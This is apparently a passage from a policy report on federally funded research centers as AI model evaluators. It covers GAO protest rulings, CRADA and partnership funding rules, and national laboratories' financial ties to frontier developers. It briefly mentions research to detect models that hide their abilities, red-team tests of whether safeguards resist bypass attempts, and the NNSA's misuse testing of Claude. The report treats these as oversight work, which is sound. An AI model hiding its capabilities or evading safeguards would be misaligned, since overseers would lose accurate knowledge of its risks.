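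The sponsor's approval did not help because a sponsor can approve a center's work for private companies only within the limits of the ban. Kaman's request for approval had not mentioned the Air Force competition. The Energy Department had relied on general assurances that Sandia would not compete directly with the private sector, and neither agency appeared to have considered how large Sandia's role would be.

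Energy Compression Research won its protest but did not get the contract. Kaman had already done about half the work, so GAO recommended only that the company recover the costs of its proposal and protest. The company asked for more, arguing that the Air Force had deliberately delayed telling it about the award. A protest within ten days of the award would have suspended the work, but the Air Force took nine days to telephone the company. GAO's *B-243650.3, May 11, 1992* (1992) noted that the Air Force had not explained the delay, but still refused to recommend giving the company the contract because its proposal was technically unacceptable and cost more than the Air Force had available.

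These decisions suggest that the ban is real but that a private firm may gain little by enforcing it. They predate the 1994 exception for research laboratories. If the same dispute arose today, Sandia could argue that the exception covered the Air Force's announcement, which sought exploratory research.

GAO's *Lovelace Scientific and Technical Services* (2016) involved a competition that the ban permits. The Department of Homeland Security was choosing an operator for its biodefense FFRDC in Maryland. It kept the existing operator, a Battelle affiliate, at an estimated cost of $480.6 million, although Lovelace had proposed $459.8 million. Lovelace alleged bias and claimed the existing operator had an unfair advantage in information.

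GAO denied the protest. The department had reasonable grounds for marking Lovelace down. For example, some of Lovelace's proposed key staff lacked security clearances, and its laboratory director could not sign binding contracts. Any advantage the incumbent had gained from running the center was a normal result of holding the contract. The same reasoning would probably apply to a competition for an AI testing laboratory. A challenger would find it hard to match an operator with several years of experience in classified model evaluations, but the operator's knowledge alone would not count as a conflict.

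### Three examples

A federal department plans to license a chatbot and requests proposals to test three commercial models for security flaws. Two private evaluators bid, and so does a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) that another agency sponsors. The ban clearly applies, and the department should reject the center's bid.

The center might instead join one of the private evaluators as a subcontractor. The Sandia decision suggests that it would still be competing if it designed the tests and did 40 percent of the work. This would be less certain if its contribution were minor and did not affect who won.

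The type of contract also matters. Suppose the Defense Department announced a research program to develop new methods for detecting whether a model is hiding its abilities. Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute could probably respond under the 1994 law. MITRE's National Security Engineering Center could not respond on that basis, because it is not on the department's list of eligible laboratories.

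This time the center does not bid, but a commercial division of its parent bids to test the three chatbots. The ban on competing for contracts does not stop the division. The center's sponsor could have extended the ban to the parent under the codified text, but most sponsors have had no reason to consider AI testing when writing their agreements.

The department would still have to apply the general conflict rules. The parent could have an unfair advantage if its center had helped write the requirements, but the department might see no problem if the center had only answered a routine request for information. A private evaluator that lost to the parent would probably have to show a specific conflict, not just that the parent also runs an FFRDC.

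The department cancels the competition and asks the center directly to do the tests. One of the private evaluators objects that it offers the same service.

The result depends on whether the department sponsors the center. A sponsor can generally assign work without a competition if it fits the center's purpose, mission or special competency. Gallo explains that the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 allows agencies to skip competition to establish or maintain an essential research capability at an FFRDC. A center that receives work this way has not bid against anyone, so the ban on competing for contracts does not apply. The evaluator's best chance to object might be when the sponsor next reviews the center and has to consider alternative sources.

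A department that does not sponsor the center may use it under the Economy Act only if the work is not otherwise available from the private sector. The *FAR Overhaul* requires the department to give the sponsor documentation about competition with domestic private industry, along with any determination that the Economy Act requires. An existing private service would make the department's use of the center much harder to justify unless the department could identify a real difference. For example, it might argue that the tests require classified information about foreign hacking methods and that the private evaluator has no staff with security clearances.

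### Does a ban on competing make a center neutral?

The ban gives a center some independence from the companies it tests. Because the center cannot bid for federal AI contracts, it does not gain a sale when an agency rejects a developer's model. It also has less reason to disparage private evaluators' work, or to keep a good testing method secret to win the next contract. Developers may therefore share more information with it.

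However, the ban mainly addresses reasons a center might have to judge a developer's model too harshly. Critics of industry influence usually worry about testers that are too lenient, and a center can have reasons for leniency without competing with anyone. Its staff might use the model every day to write software and analyze data, so a report that led the developer to withdraw or restrict it would disrupt their own work. A center might also hope to continue a joint research project with the developer. Neither the rule on privileged access nor the rule on federal contracts prevents a center from being a developer's customer or research partner.

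The ban also may not remove rivalry completely, because it exempts parents. A parent that sold its own AI model to federal agencies could benefit from poor results for other developers.

The ban on competing with industry rules out one kind of stake in a center's test results, but it does not establish that the center is neutral. A sponsor would still need to ask what the center buys from developers, what research it shares with them and what its parent organization sells.

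### Private evaluators as a limit on FFRDC work

The ban is also part of a wider policy of using FFRDCs only where other sources are inadequate. If private companies became good at testing AI, they could argue that the government no longer needed an FFRDC to do it.

Contractors have made similar arguments about other technical work for decades. Gallo cites a 1997 Defense Science Board report that found no justification for the lack of competition for much of FFRDCs' work. In 2016 the Defense Business Board, an advisory committee of business leaders, concluded that for-profit companies could provide most of the technical services once available only from FFRDCs. But it saw good reasons to keep using the centers in many cases, including their access to confidential competitive information and the need to avoid potential conflicts of interest. Even the Professional Services Council, the contractors'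 trade group, acknowledged that FFRDCs maintain specialized test facilities that contractors lack.

The private sector already offers AI testing. In 2025 Scale AI, a company that provides data and evaluations to AI developers, announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute to jointly develop new tests, which might cover subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers of any size could then pay for or otherwise arrange testing with Scale, and choose whether to share the results with the institute and its foreign counterparts. Scale argued that this would save governments from building their own testing infrastructure, which it called costly and unlikely to meet demand.

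Under this division of labor, the government would help design the tests and private companies would run them, leaving little routine testing for an FFRDC. But a voluntary service that lets developers keep their results private cannot fully replace tests that the government commissions, particularly those that use classified information.

The institute, since renamed CAISI, has made its own testing agreements with developers. It is unclear how much testing its partnership with Scale has produced. In June 2025, Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought a 49 percent stake in Scale for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang.

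Meta's investment in Scale weakens the case for treating the company as a replacement for an FFRDC. Scale could still run technically sound tests, but a rival of Meta might reasonably hesitate to give it an unreleased model. An agency could define the service it needs as testing by an organization with no financial ties to any frontier developer, and then conclude that Scale does not offer it, though other private evaluators might. If the agency used this argument to send the work to an FFRDC, it would have to hold the center and its parent to the same standard.

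## Can an AI developer pay for or share in a national laboratory's work?

Yes. Federal law lets a company contribute money, staff or services to joint research at most national laboratories. The Energy Department also lets its laboratories do work that a company pays for in full. Some FFRDCs refuse private clients, but no general rule requires them to. Whether a center can accept private clients depends on what its sponsor has agreed to.

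### The case for FFRDC assessors

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes having existing Defense Department federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) assess frontier models. The belief that developers cannot fund FFRDCs is central to the plan. The plan responds to Executive Order 14409, under which national security agencies write classified benchmarks for AI models' hacking abilities and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed the threshold.

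Liu objects that the NSA helps set the standard and also judges which models meet it. No outside expert could catch a mistake, and a mistake might delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through without safeguards. Developers also could not check whether the agency was treating them alike, so some might decline to take part.

Under the proposal, an FFRDC would do the measuring:

1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmarks.
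2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns the evaluation to a suitable center. The developer gives the center access directly, under confidentiality and security terms.
3. The center tests the model in an isolated computing environment and keeps full logs. It might also test whether the model's safeguards withstand repeated attempts to bypass them.
4. The center sends its sponsor a classified report that rates the model against each standard as above the threshold, below it or undetermined.
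5. The NSA director makes the final decision.

Liu borrows this division of labor from FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services. Outside assessors examine a service, and an agency official then decides whether to accept the risk. Liu expects the centers at first to conduct 15 to 30 evaluations a year with 38 to 58 full-time staff, but calls the staffing figure very general and hypothetical. The program would cost roughly $30 million to $75 million in its first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that.

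The argument for the centers' neutrality is that they would have no stake in the result. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, FFRDCs "cannot be funded by the private companies" whose models they would assess, because their sponsoring contracts restrict outside work and competition with industry. This would be an advantage over much current testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or buy from vendors they choose. That is overstated, since NIST's testing center examines some models itself, but developers do choose and pay many of their outside evaluators.

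Liu concedes that FFRDCs "are not perfectly insulated" but argues that they would still improve on the present arrangement. This argument does not depend on the funding claim, because a second set of experts could catch the NSA's mistakes even if their laboratory had some income from industry.

### Does the law bar developer funding?

Neither restriction Liu cites bans private money. The ban on competing with industry limits a center's bids for federal contracts and its use of privileged access, and a center that accepts a developer's money for a joint project is not bidding against anyone.

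The restriction on outside work comes closer, but the FAR lets each sponsor set its terms. Under the section on *Sponsoring agreements*, a sponsor may allow or prohibit work for profit-making clients.

The Energy Department allows AI developers to pay for or share in its laboratories' work. The standard clause for its laboratories, reproduced in FindLaw's *Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement*, lets the operator accept non-sponsor work "unless otherwise provided by the contract". Another standard clause, *Technology transfer mission* (2024), makes helping American industry use federal research part of each laboratory's mission. The department expects operators to use every available means to do this, including cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) and projects that outside parties pay for.

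Some Defense Department centers are stricter. MIT Lincoln Laboratory says that FFRDCs may not work for commercial companies, and the Software Engineering Institute reported no non-federal research money in fiscal 2025. Both are among the four centers that Liu suggests, so the claim may well be accurate for them. If it is, the reason is their particular agreements, which the department could change. The claim would be wrong for Oak Ridge or Lawrence Livermore.

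To guarantee that no developer funded its assessors, the Defense Department could write a ban into the sponsoring agreements or the task orders. The ban would have to cover free services as well as money, because the proposed process has developers supply their models directly to the centers.

### How a CRADA works

Congress created cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) in 1986 to help companies turn federal research into products. The first law covered laboratories that the government runs itself, and a 1989 law added government-owned laboratories that contractors run. The current statute is 15 U.S.C. § 3710a.

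The laboratory's director signs the agreement on behalf of the agency. The partner can be almost any organization, including a company, a university, a foundation or a state government. Whether the statute applies to a laboratory depends on who owns or uses the facility and does the research there, not on whether it is an FFRDC. The Energy Department's laboratories generally qualify as government-owned facilities. A center in buildings that its operator owns might not qualify, and its power to sign a CRADA would then depend on other legislation.

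The laboratory may provide staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, with or without reimbursement, but it may not give the company money. The company may provide any of these, as well as money. For example, a developer could supply an unreleased model and two engineers and pay several laboratory scientists' salaries, while the laboratory supplied nuclear physicists and time on a supercomputer.

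The work must consist of specified research or development that fits the laboratory's mission, and the agreement cannot be a procurement contract. Developing a new way to measure whether a model can help design a weapon would fit this description well, but running a standard test so that the developer could advertise the score would not.

When choosing a partner for joint research, the laboratory's director must give special consideration to small businesses and preference to businesses located in the United States that agree to manufacture there. The operator must publicize opportunities for joint research unless the idea for the project came from outside the laboratory. A developer that proposes its own project can therefore get an agreement without the laboratory offering its rivals the same opportunity.

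**Agency approval.** The operator of a contractor-operated laboratory prepares a joint work statement describing the project's purpose and scope and each party's responsibilities. It submits this statement and the proposed CRADA to the agency, which has 30 days to approve them, reject them or ask for changes. The agency must explain a rejection in writing. It may waive the review.

The Energy Department increasingly approves routine types of projects in advance. Under its current order, *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2026), which took effect in August 2026, a contracting officer can approve a "master scope of work", a detailed description of a routine type of project. The laboratory's operator can then start a new project without individual approval if it determines in writing that the project fits the description. The operator must regularly report the agreements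 it has approved, and the department must withdraw any delegated authority that the operator misuses.

This faster route is for projects that have low statutory, financial and national security risk and raise no concerns about human or animal subjects. The order does not list a laboratory's other dealings with the partner as a risk factor, so a CRADA with a developer could qualify as low-risk even if the laboratory was testing that developer's models for the government. A security official must specifically approve classified projects, so an agreement about nuclear weapons knowledge would get closer attention, though the official would mainly be concerned with protecting secrets.

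The order binds an operator only when the department adds its requirements to the operator's contract. The department did this quickly for at least one laboratory, Fermilab, whose contract listed the new order by August 18, 2026.

**Patents and licenses.** The company may keep inventions made solely by its own employees, normally in return for giving the government a free license to use them. If a laboratory employee makes or helps make an invention, the company can choose an exclusive license for an agreed field of use. The government keeps a free license to that invention too, and in exceptional circumstances, such as an unmet health or safety need, it can require the company to license it to others.

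The laboratory can pay inventors part of its royalties, which could give them a financial stake in a later test. Suppose a laboratory scientist invents a filter that stops a chatbot from answering questions about nuclear weapons, and the developer licenses it. The scientist would be a poor choice to test whether the filter works, because a failure could reduce their royalties.

**Protection of results.** The laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it gets from the company, and the statute sets no time limit on this duty. For up to five years, the agency may also protect new information that the project produces, including from Freedom of Information Act requests, if the information would have fallen into either category had the company supplied it. The agency can extend this to 30 years if the information could reasonably take that long to commercialize.

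It is unclear how this applies to an unfavorable safety result. A detailed method for bypassing a model's safeguards could plausibly qualify as confidential commercial information. A statement that the model failed a test is harder to describe that way, though the developer might argue that disclosing the result would damage its business. The operator must give the Energy Department a final technical report, but the public will not see a report marked as protected until the protection ends. The agreement may also let the developer review publications.

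### Conflict-of-interest rules for CRADAs

The CRADA statute treats conflicts of interest mainly as a problem of individual conduct. Each agency must check that its standards for employees cover the situations CRADAs are likely to create, such as a former employee negotiating an agreement with the agency. If current law does not let the agency resolve a conflict, it must propose changes to Congress. The statute does not prohibit a laboratory from testing its partner's products.

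The Energy Department's contract clause is broader. It requires an operator to have procedures that "seek to avoid" both organizational and personal conflicts of interest. The operator must also try to avoid the appearance of a conflict, and must submit the procedures to the contracting officer for approval. Berkeley Lab cites this clause as the source of its own technology transfer requirements.

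Under one of the required procedures, the operator must conduct government-funded projects in a way that avoids actual or apparent conflicts with work the government does not fund. If a laboratory tested a developer's model for the government while that developer paid for another project, the operator would have to consider whether the payments created a conflict. The clause does not specify a remedy, so the operator might decide that separate teams were enough.

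Under another procedure, an operator must notify the contracting officer before evaluating a funding proposal for the department if the proposal comes from a company that licenses the operator's inventions. This duty would not normally apply to a safety test, because an AI model is not a funding proposal, but a sponsor could easily extend it to cover safety tests.

Employees who play a substantial part in negotiating, approving or carrying out a CRADA must also certify that they have no financial interest in the partner, although the contracting officer can allow minor interests. This requirement does not cover colleagues who test the same developer's model under a separate government task.

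### Other ways to pay or contribute

**Strategic partnership projects.** A company that wants the laboratory to do work for it, without taking part itself, can pay for a strategic partnership project. The client pays the full cost under the standard contract clause, *Strategic partnership projects program* (2024), and the operator must keep records showing that the department's own funds did not support the project. The client usually gets the patent rights to any resulting inventions.

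Non-federal Strategic Partnership Projects contradict the funding claim most directly, because an AI developer could use one to pay a national laboratory to test the developer's own model. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Non-Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026) describes the program as giving outsiders access to specialized facilities and expertise when private ones are inadequate. The main legal obstacle is that the work may not put the laboratory in direct competition with the domestic private sector.

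A laboratory could probably accept a developer's money to check a model's answers about nuclear design against classified weapons data, because few if any private companies could do that work. An ordinary test for software vulnerabilities would be harder to justify, since private evaluators already offer it. The limit on competing with private companies would therefore tend to direct developers' money to the most sensitive tests, where the government most needs an independent opinion and has the fewest alternatives.

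A company that pays the full cost gets no public subsidy, but the laboratory still has a stake in keeping it as a client. One aim of these projects is to help laboratories maintain their core skills. A group that employed ten specialists on a developer's project would want the developer to renew it.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026) is a separate order that covers work other federal agencies pay for. The Commerce Department could use it to commission a test from an Energy Department laboratory without the developer paying.

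Some operators' contracts also allow **Agreements for Commercializing Technology**, under which the company again pays in full but the operator does the research at its own risk. This could give the operator a direct financial interest in keeping the company satisfied, so a sponsor should check for these agreements before it assigns a test.

A company can sign a user agreement to run its own experiments at a laboratory facility, such as a supercomputer or an X-ray source. The Department of Energy generally charges the full cost if the company wants to keep its results private, and may waive the fee if the company will publish them. The agreement creates a fairly weak tie between an AI developer and the laboratory if the developer is one of hundreds of users, but the tie would be stronger if the developer took up a large share of a machine's time.

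A developer may license a laboratory's invention and pay royalties on it. The contract clause also covers cases where an operator holds shares in outside companies as a result of its licensing. Royalties and shares both give the laboratory a reason to want the licensee to succeed. A laboratory may also buy a commercial license to use the developer's model, in which case any conflict would come from a discount or from the laboratory's reliance on the product.

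A laboratory can accept donated credits, which are prepaid use of a developer's model, as a contribution of services under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Credits may be harder to notice than cash because a laboratory that receives free model use has no spending to report.

| Route | What the developer provides | What could bias a test |
|---|---|---|
| CRADA | Money, staff, models or other resources | Dependence on the partner; royalties from joint inventions |
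| Strategic partnership project | Full cost of the work | Hope of further projects |
| Agreement for Commercializing Technology | Full cost of the work | The operator's own financial risk |
| User agreement | A fee, or published results | Reliance on one large user |
| License of laboratory technology | Royalties or shares | Income that grows with the developer's sales |
| Donated credits | Free use of a model | Loss of the credits after a bad result |

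### Government-run laboratories use the same agreements

The ability to sign CRADAs does not distinguish FFRDCs from in-government institutes. Both use the same statute, and government-run laboratories had the power first.

NIST's testing center relied on cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) from the beginning, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. A day after the government announced the institute, NIST (2023) invited organizations to join a consortium to support its work. Members would sign a CRADA and contribute expertise, along with models, data, products, infrastructure or space for visiting researchers. Any organization with relevant abilities could apply, including the companies whose models the institute would later test.

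Under the statute, a contractor-operated laboratory needs its agency's approval before it signs an agreement, unless the agency waives the requirement. The director of a government-run laboratory can sign without prior approval, although the agency may reserve 30 days to reject the agreement or require changes. The statute therefore places the contractor under closer supervision, though approval in advance under a master scope of work reduces the difference.

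A partner's money may also be especially useful to a government-run laboratory, because the statute lets the laboratory use CRADA funds to hire people who do not count toward the agency's limits on staff numbers. An institute with a hiring freeze and a long list of models to test could, in principle, use a developer's money to hire evaluators. Nothing in the statute would stop the institute from assigning them to that developer's model, so it would need its own rule against this.

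### Example: a testing group that uses donated credits

A national laboratory has an annual budget of $3 billion. The Energy Department pays one small group there $6 million a year to test AI models. Developer A gives the group $4 million a year in model credits under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA).

Relative to the laboratory's budget, A's contribution is tiny:

$4 million ÷ $3 billion = 0.13 percent

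Relative to the group's resources, it is very large:

$4 million ÷ ($6 million + $4 million) = 40 percent

Both figures are correct, but the second is a better guide to the risk of bias. Losing the credits would barely affect the laboratory as a whole, but it would take away two-fifths of the group's resources, and the sponsor would have to raise its payment by two-thirds to replace them. The group also makes the small decisions that can bias a test result.

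The FAR's 70 percent minimum for government funding would not reveal the problem, because it applies to the whole laboratory. The laboratory could easily meet it even though the group gets only 60 percent of its resources from the government.

The credits may also cost A much less than $4 million. If A can provide the computing for $1 million, it spends a quarter of what the group would have to pay to buy it. A could therefore acquire considerable influence cheaply, even if it had no intention of using that influence.

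How the group uses the credits matters too. If it uses them only to test A's models, they are mainly a form of access, which any tester needs. Losing them would stop the tests of A but not affect the group's other work. The group's position is worse if it also relies on A's model to write its testing software and grade the answers of rival models. A could then disrupt the whole program by withdrawing the credits, and B could reasonably object to having a competitor's product grade B's models.

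The cleanest solution is for the sponsor to buy the credits at the normal price. This would cost $4 million a year, or 8 to 20 percent of the annual budget Liu suggests for the Defense Department's program after its first year. If the sponsor could not afford this, it could require A to commit the credits for several years, so that A could not withdraw them after a bad result. It could also limit the credits to tests of A's own models and require the laboratory to report outside contributions separately for each testing group.

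The same gift would be much easier to notice at NIST's testing center. It would equal 40 percent of the center's $10 million annual allocation, so even a summary of the whole institute's finances should show it.

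## What ties do FFRDC operators have with frontier developers today?

The Energy Department's laboratories use frontier developers' models, do research with the developers, accept free and discounted computing from them, and help test their models. One laboratory often does several of these at once. Outside the Energy Department, the known ties are smaller, and most involve the parent organization rather than the FFRDC itself.

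As with donated credits, the risk of bias depends mainly on whether the testers themselves rely on the developer's support. Companies and agencies have published many of the amounts but very little about which staff rely on that support.

### The Genesis Mission Consortium

Many of the newest ties come from the Genesis Mission, a program led by the Energy Department to speed up scientific research with AI. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025. The order, which Nuclear Engineering International reproduces in part, requires the department to set up ways to work with outside partners that have advanced AI, including CRADAs and user facility partnerships. A laboratory that works with an AI developer is therefore doing what the department, its sponsor, wants.

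The first agreements were memorandums of understanding with 24 organizations in December 2025. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI among them. Such memorandums usually set out intentions and leave details for later. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the company's memorandum as a framework for sharing information, to be followed by agreements on specific projects.

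The department then launched the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026 to bring companies and laboratories together. RTI International, a nonprofit research institute, administers it through a unit called TechWerx. By July the members included 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies, as well as all 17 national laboratories and five plants and sites of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Members "intend to contribute" computing power, AI tokens, expertise or other support in kind, according to *Genesis Mission*, slides by Myshatyn (2026) for Idaho National Laboratory. Tokens are the units in which developers measure and charge for model use.

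In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced commitments of more than $800 million, including computing, access to models, scientific expertise and some direct funding. On October 8 the White House announced that eleven companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, gives the sums for Anthropic and Google.

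| Company | Pledge, October 2026 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion | 42% |
| AMD | $500 million | 21% |
| OpenAI | $200 million | 8% |
| Anthropic | $150 million | 6% |
| Google | $150 million | 6% |
| Six other companies together | about $400 million | 17% |

Nvidia and AMD, which make AI chips, account for more than three-fifths of the total. The three frontier developers in the table pledged $500 million between them. The chipmakers are not neutral about the developers either, because the developers are among their largest customers.

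The laboratories will receive far less than $2.4 billion in cash. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* that Nvidia's five-year pledge will support university research, quantum computing and cloud providers that serve the government. Nvidia has not disclosed the split, and none of the three uses is specifically for national laboratories. The Genesis Mission also supports more than 15 federal agencies. Computing is scarce, and 凤凰网 notes that it is unclear how the companies will reserve the promised capacity for researchers. It is also unclear whether the October total includes the July commitments.

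Even a small part of the total could be significant for the FFRDCs. Suppose a quarter of it reached them, spread evenly over five years:

$2.4 billion × 25 percent ÷ 5 = $120 million a year

That would be nearly half of the $256.7 million businesses paid for research at all FFRDCs in fiscal 2025, though the official statistics might not count donated credits.

### What the laboratories receive

OpenAI itemized its earlier contribution in July. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) lists the following:

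- $4 million of access to Codex, its coding agent, for about 2,000 researchers at laboratories and universities
- $3 million of model use for two large research campaigns
- up to $10 million of model use for researchers who pay $2.5 million
- early access to some models and features for "trusted national-laboratory leaders"
- access to its specialized biology model and its advanced hacking capabilities for selected laboratory researchers.

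The first three items are worth at most $14.5 million at OpenAI's prices. If the $200 million that the company pledged in October includes them, they are a small part of it.

The discount may create more dependence than the free access. A research group that spends $500,000 a year at the discounted rate gets model use that would cost $2 million at full price. If OpenAI ended the discount, the group would have to pay four times as much for the same use. If the group also tested OpenAI's models, it would have a clear reason to avoid upsetting the company.

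Google committed $40 million in tokens and cloud credits in July. According to *Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery* (Kohli and Narain, 2026), Google will give Genesis award recipients access to its scientific tools, including AlphaEvolve, an agent that designs algorithms. It will also provide its Gemini models for one year to tens of thousands of laboratory users in research, operations and management. After that, the laboratories will have to pay, negotiate an extension or switch to another product. The users may include managers who approve reports on AI tests, so separating the testers from the scientists who use Gemini would not entirely remove the tie.

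Some laboratories would already find it hard to give up these products quickly. A materials scientist at the National Laboratory of the Rockies told Kohli and Narain that Gemini had cut microscope calibration from more than 90 minutes to about 13. Google chose this example to promote Gemini, but it also illustrates how a laboratory comes to depend on a product. If a test result led Google to restrict Gemini, the laboratory's experiments could slow down.

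### How the program makes industry ties harder to avoid

The Energy Department required large teams applying for a share of $293 million in Genesis funding to include an industry partner, and encouraged small teams to do the same. A laboratory that wanted to lead a large project therefore needed a company on its team, though not necessarily an AI developer. Wilkinson reports that more companies took part in the first 278 awards than any other type of organization.

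The laboratories have a substantial stake in the Genesis Mission. Los Alamos and Sandia alone will lead 13 projects, according to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026). *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) puts the first-year total at 297. The department has tied so much of this work to the success of commercial AI that a laboratory might worry a damaging test result would embarrass the department as well as the developer.

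The legal form of the awards also affects which conflict rules apply. The Department of Energy's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612* (2026) includes an "other transaction agreement" between the department and the recipient, and an "AI Bridge" agreement for work with the department's laboratories. Other transactions are generally outside the FAR, so the conflict rules in *Subpart 9.5* do not automatically cover a company that receives one. The laboratory's duties under its own operating contract still apply, which leaves the laboratory and its sponsor to find any conflict.

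Developers could also help design tests through the consortium's working groups. One group covers AI model development and validation, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes the groups as "member-driven". Validation here may mean little more than checking that a model gives accurate scientific answers. But if a laboratory later used the group's methods to judge dangerous capabilities, the companies being tested would have helped design the test.

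The laboratories are also becoming model builders. The Department of Energy has announced a class of open-weight models for science, which it is developing with industry partners. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. A laboratory that helped build one would have a stake in its reputation and should not be the only tester of that model or its closest competitors.

### Agreements between individual laboratories and AI companies

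Several laboratories had ties with developers before the consortium existed.

| Laboratory or agency | Company | Activity | Kind of tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | OpenAI | Tests of how scientists can safely use AI in biology laboratories, announced in 2024 | Research partner and evaluator |
| Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia | OpenAI | Shared use of OpenAI models on the Venado supercomputer, announced in 2025 | Customer |
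| NNSA and Energy Department laboratories | Anthropic | Nuclear safety tests and a filter for nuclear conversations, 2024–2025 | Evaluator and research partner |
| Livermore | Anthropic | Use of Claude by laboratory staff, before December 2025 | Customer |
| Pacific Northwest | Google | Mathematical research with AlphaEvolve, reported in 2026 | User of a developer's tools |
| Argonne and Los Alamos | Nvidia | New supercomputers, announced in 2025 | Customer and research partner |
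| Oak Ridge | AMD | Two new computers, Lux and Discovery, announced in 2025 | Customer and research partner |

In their accounts of the work at Los Alamos, Livermore and the NNSA, OpenAI and Anthropic do not state the legal instrument used or the amount either side paid, so the ties are hard to judge. A laboratory that paid the normal price for Claude would have a fairly weak conflict, but the conflict would be stronger if it received Claude free in return for publicity.

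OpenAI has all the main kinds of tie with Los Alamos. It put its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, where researchers from the three nuclear weapons laboratories share them. OpenAI and Los Alamos also developed tests of how scientists can safely use multimodal AI, which works with images or sound as well as text, during laboratory work. OpenAI describes these tests as more realistic than written questions about biology.

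If the government asked Los Alamos to decide whether a new OpenAI model gave dangerous help with biology, the laboratory would be judging a partner and supplier. Its scientists would not necessarily be lenient, since the biologists who design the tests may never use Venado and a large weapons laboratory can survive without OpenAI. But other parts of the laboratory would have an interest in the outcome, so the sponsor would have to consider whether *Part 35*'s requirement to be free of conflicts allowed Los Alamos to do the test alone.

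OpenAI's "Atlas of the Machine-Accessible Frontier", one of its two new research campaigns, raises a similar problem. It would examine where AI can already support important scientific advances, partly to help governments tell which problems are now within reach. OpenAI is donating the use of its models for what is effectively an assessment of what frontier models can do. The company would benefit commercially from impressive results, and it may also want results that reassure regulators about risk. An independent group with access to several companies' models would be a better choice to check the findings.

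OpenAI also describes an event at which more than 1,000 scientists from nine laboratories tried frontier models on problems in their own fields and gave structured feedback to help develop future systems. The event probably taught the scientists a good deal about the models' weaknesses, but it was partly meant to improve a commercial product. This is different from a safety test that might lead the government to ask a company to delay a release.

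The NNSA's work with Anthropic is the clearest public example of the Energy Department testing a developer's model. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) describes a pilot in which the agency looked for ways to misuse Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example to help develop nuclear weapons. The pilot was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, citing the sensitivity of the subject.

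The two sides then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear technology into harmless and concerning ones. The NNSA supplied a list of risk indicators, and the developers tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The agency checked the classifier's answers. Anthropic reports 96 percent accuracy in preliminary tests and has deployed the classifier on conversations with Claude.

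This project improved Claude's safeguards in a field where few people outside government can legally hold the necessary knowledge. But it also makes the NNSA a poor choice as the only judge of whether the classifier works. The agency chose the risk indicators and helped refine the system, so it would be faulting its own work if it found that spies could easily evade the classifier. Another laboratory could repeat the test with prompts the original team had never seen.

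The NNSA was also a possible customer. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the partnership had spent more than a year looking for ways to use Claude safely in top secret environments. An agency that hopes to use a model has a good reason to test it strictly, because it would suffer from any security failure. But officials who have argued for adopting the model may be reluctant to report that it is unsafe.

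In December 2025 Anthropic listed the classifier and the use of Claude at Livermore as "past projects" with the department. It also described a new multi-year partnership that could affect all 17 laboratories, but worded much of it as an aim, saying for example that it "seeks to provide" access to Claude and a team of engineers. The announcement does not show that each laboratory has signed an agreement.

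Anthropic's wider relationship with the government has since become more complicated. The Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk, a label agencies more often apply to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments. In August 2026 a California judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The following month, however, Anthropic lost its legal fight to remove the label (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

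Two weeks later, Anthropic donated to the Genesis Mission. It was therefore supporting the Energy Department, which sponsors one group of FFRDCs, while in a dispute with the Defense Department, which sponsors another. An Energy Department laboratory might have a reason to judge Claude leniently, while a Defense Department center might be under pressure to justify the risk label. Livermore could face both problems, since it has used Claude and is the Defense Department's partner in a Genesis biosecurity project, according to GovConWire.

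Some laboratories have indirect ties to frontier developers through Nvidia and AMD, which supply computers to both. Nvidia is working with the Energy Department on the department's largest scientific supercomputer, at Argonne, and supports seven new systems there and at Los Alamos. AMD has a similar role at Oak Ridge. A laboratory could probably test an OpenAI model fairly even if it ran the test on Nvidia chips. It would have a more direct conflict if the government asked it to compare Nvidia's and AMD's chips or to assess a model that Nvidia had built.

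### MITRE, the Software Engineering Institute and RAND

Operators outside the Energy Department have not received pledges as large as those in the Genesis Mission. Their ties also show why a sponsor needs to look at the parent organization separately.

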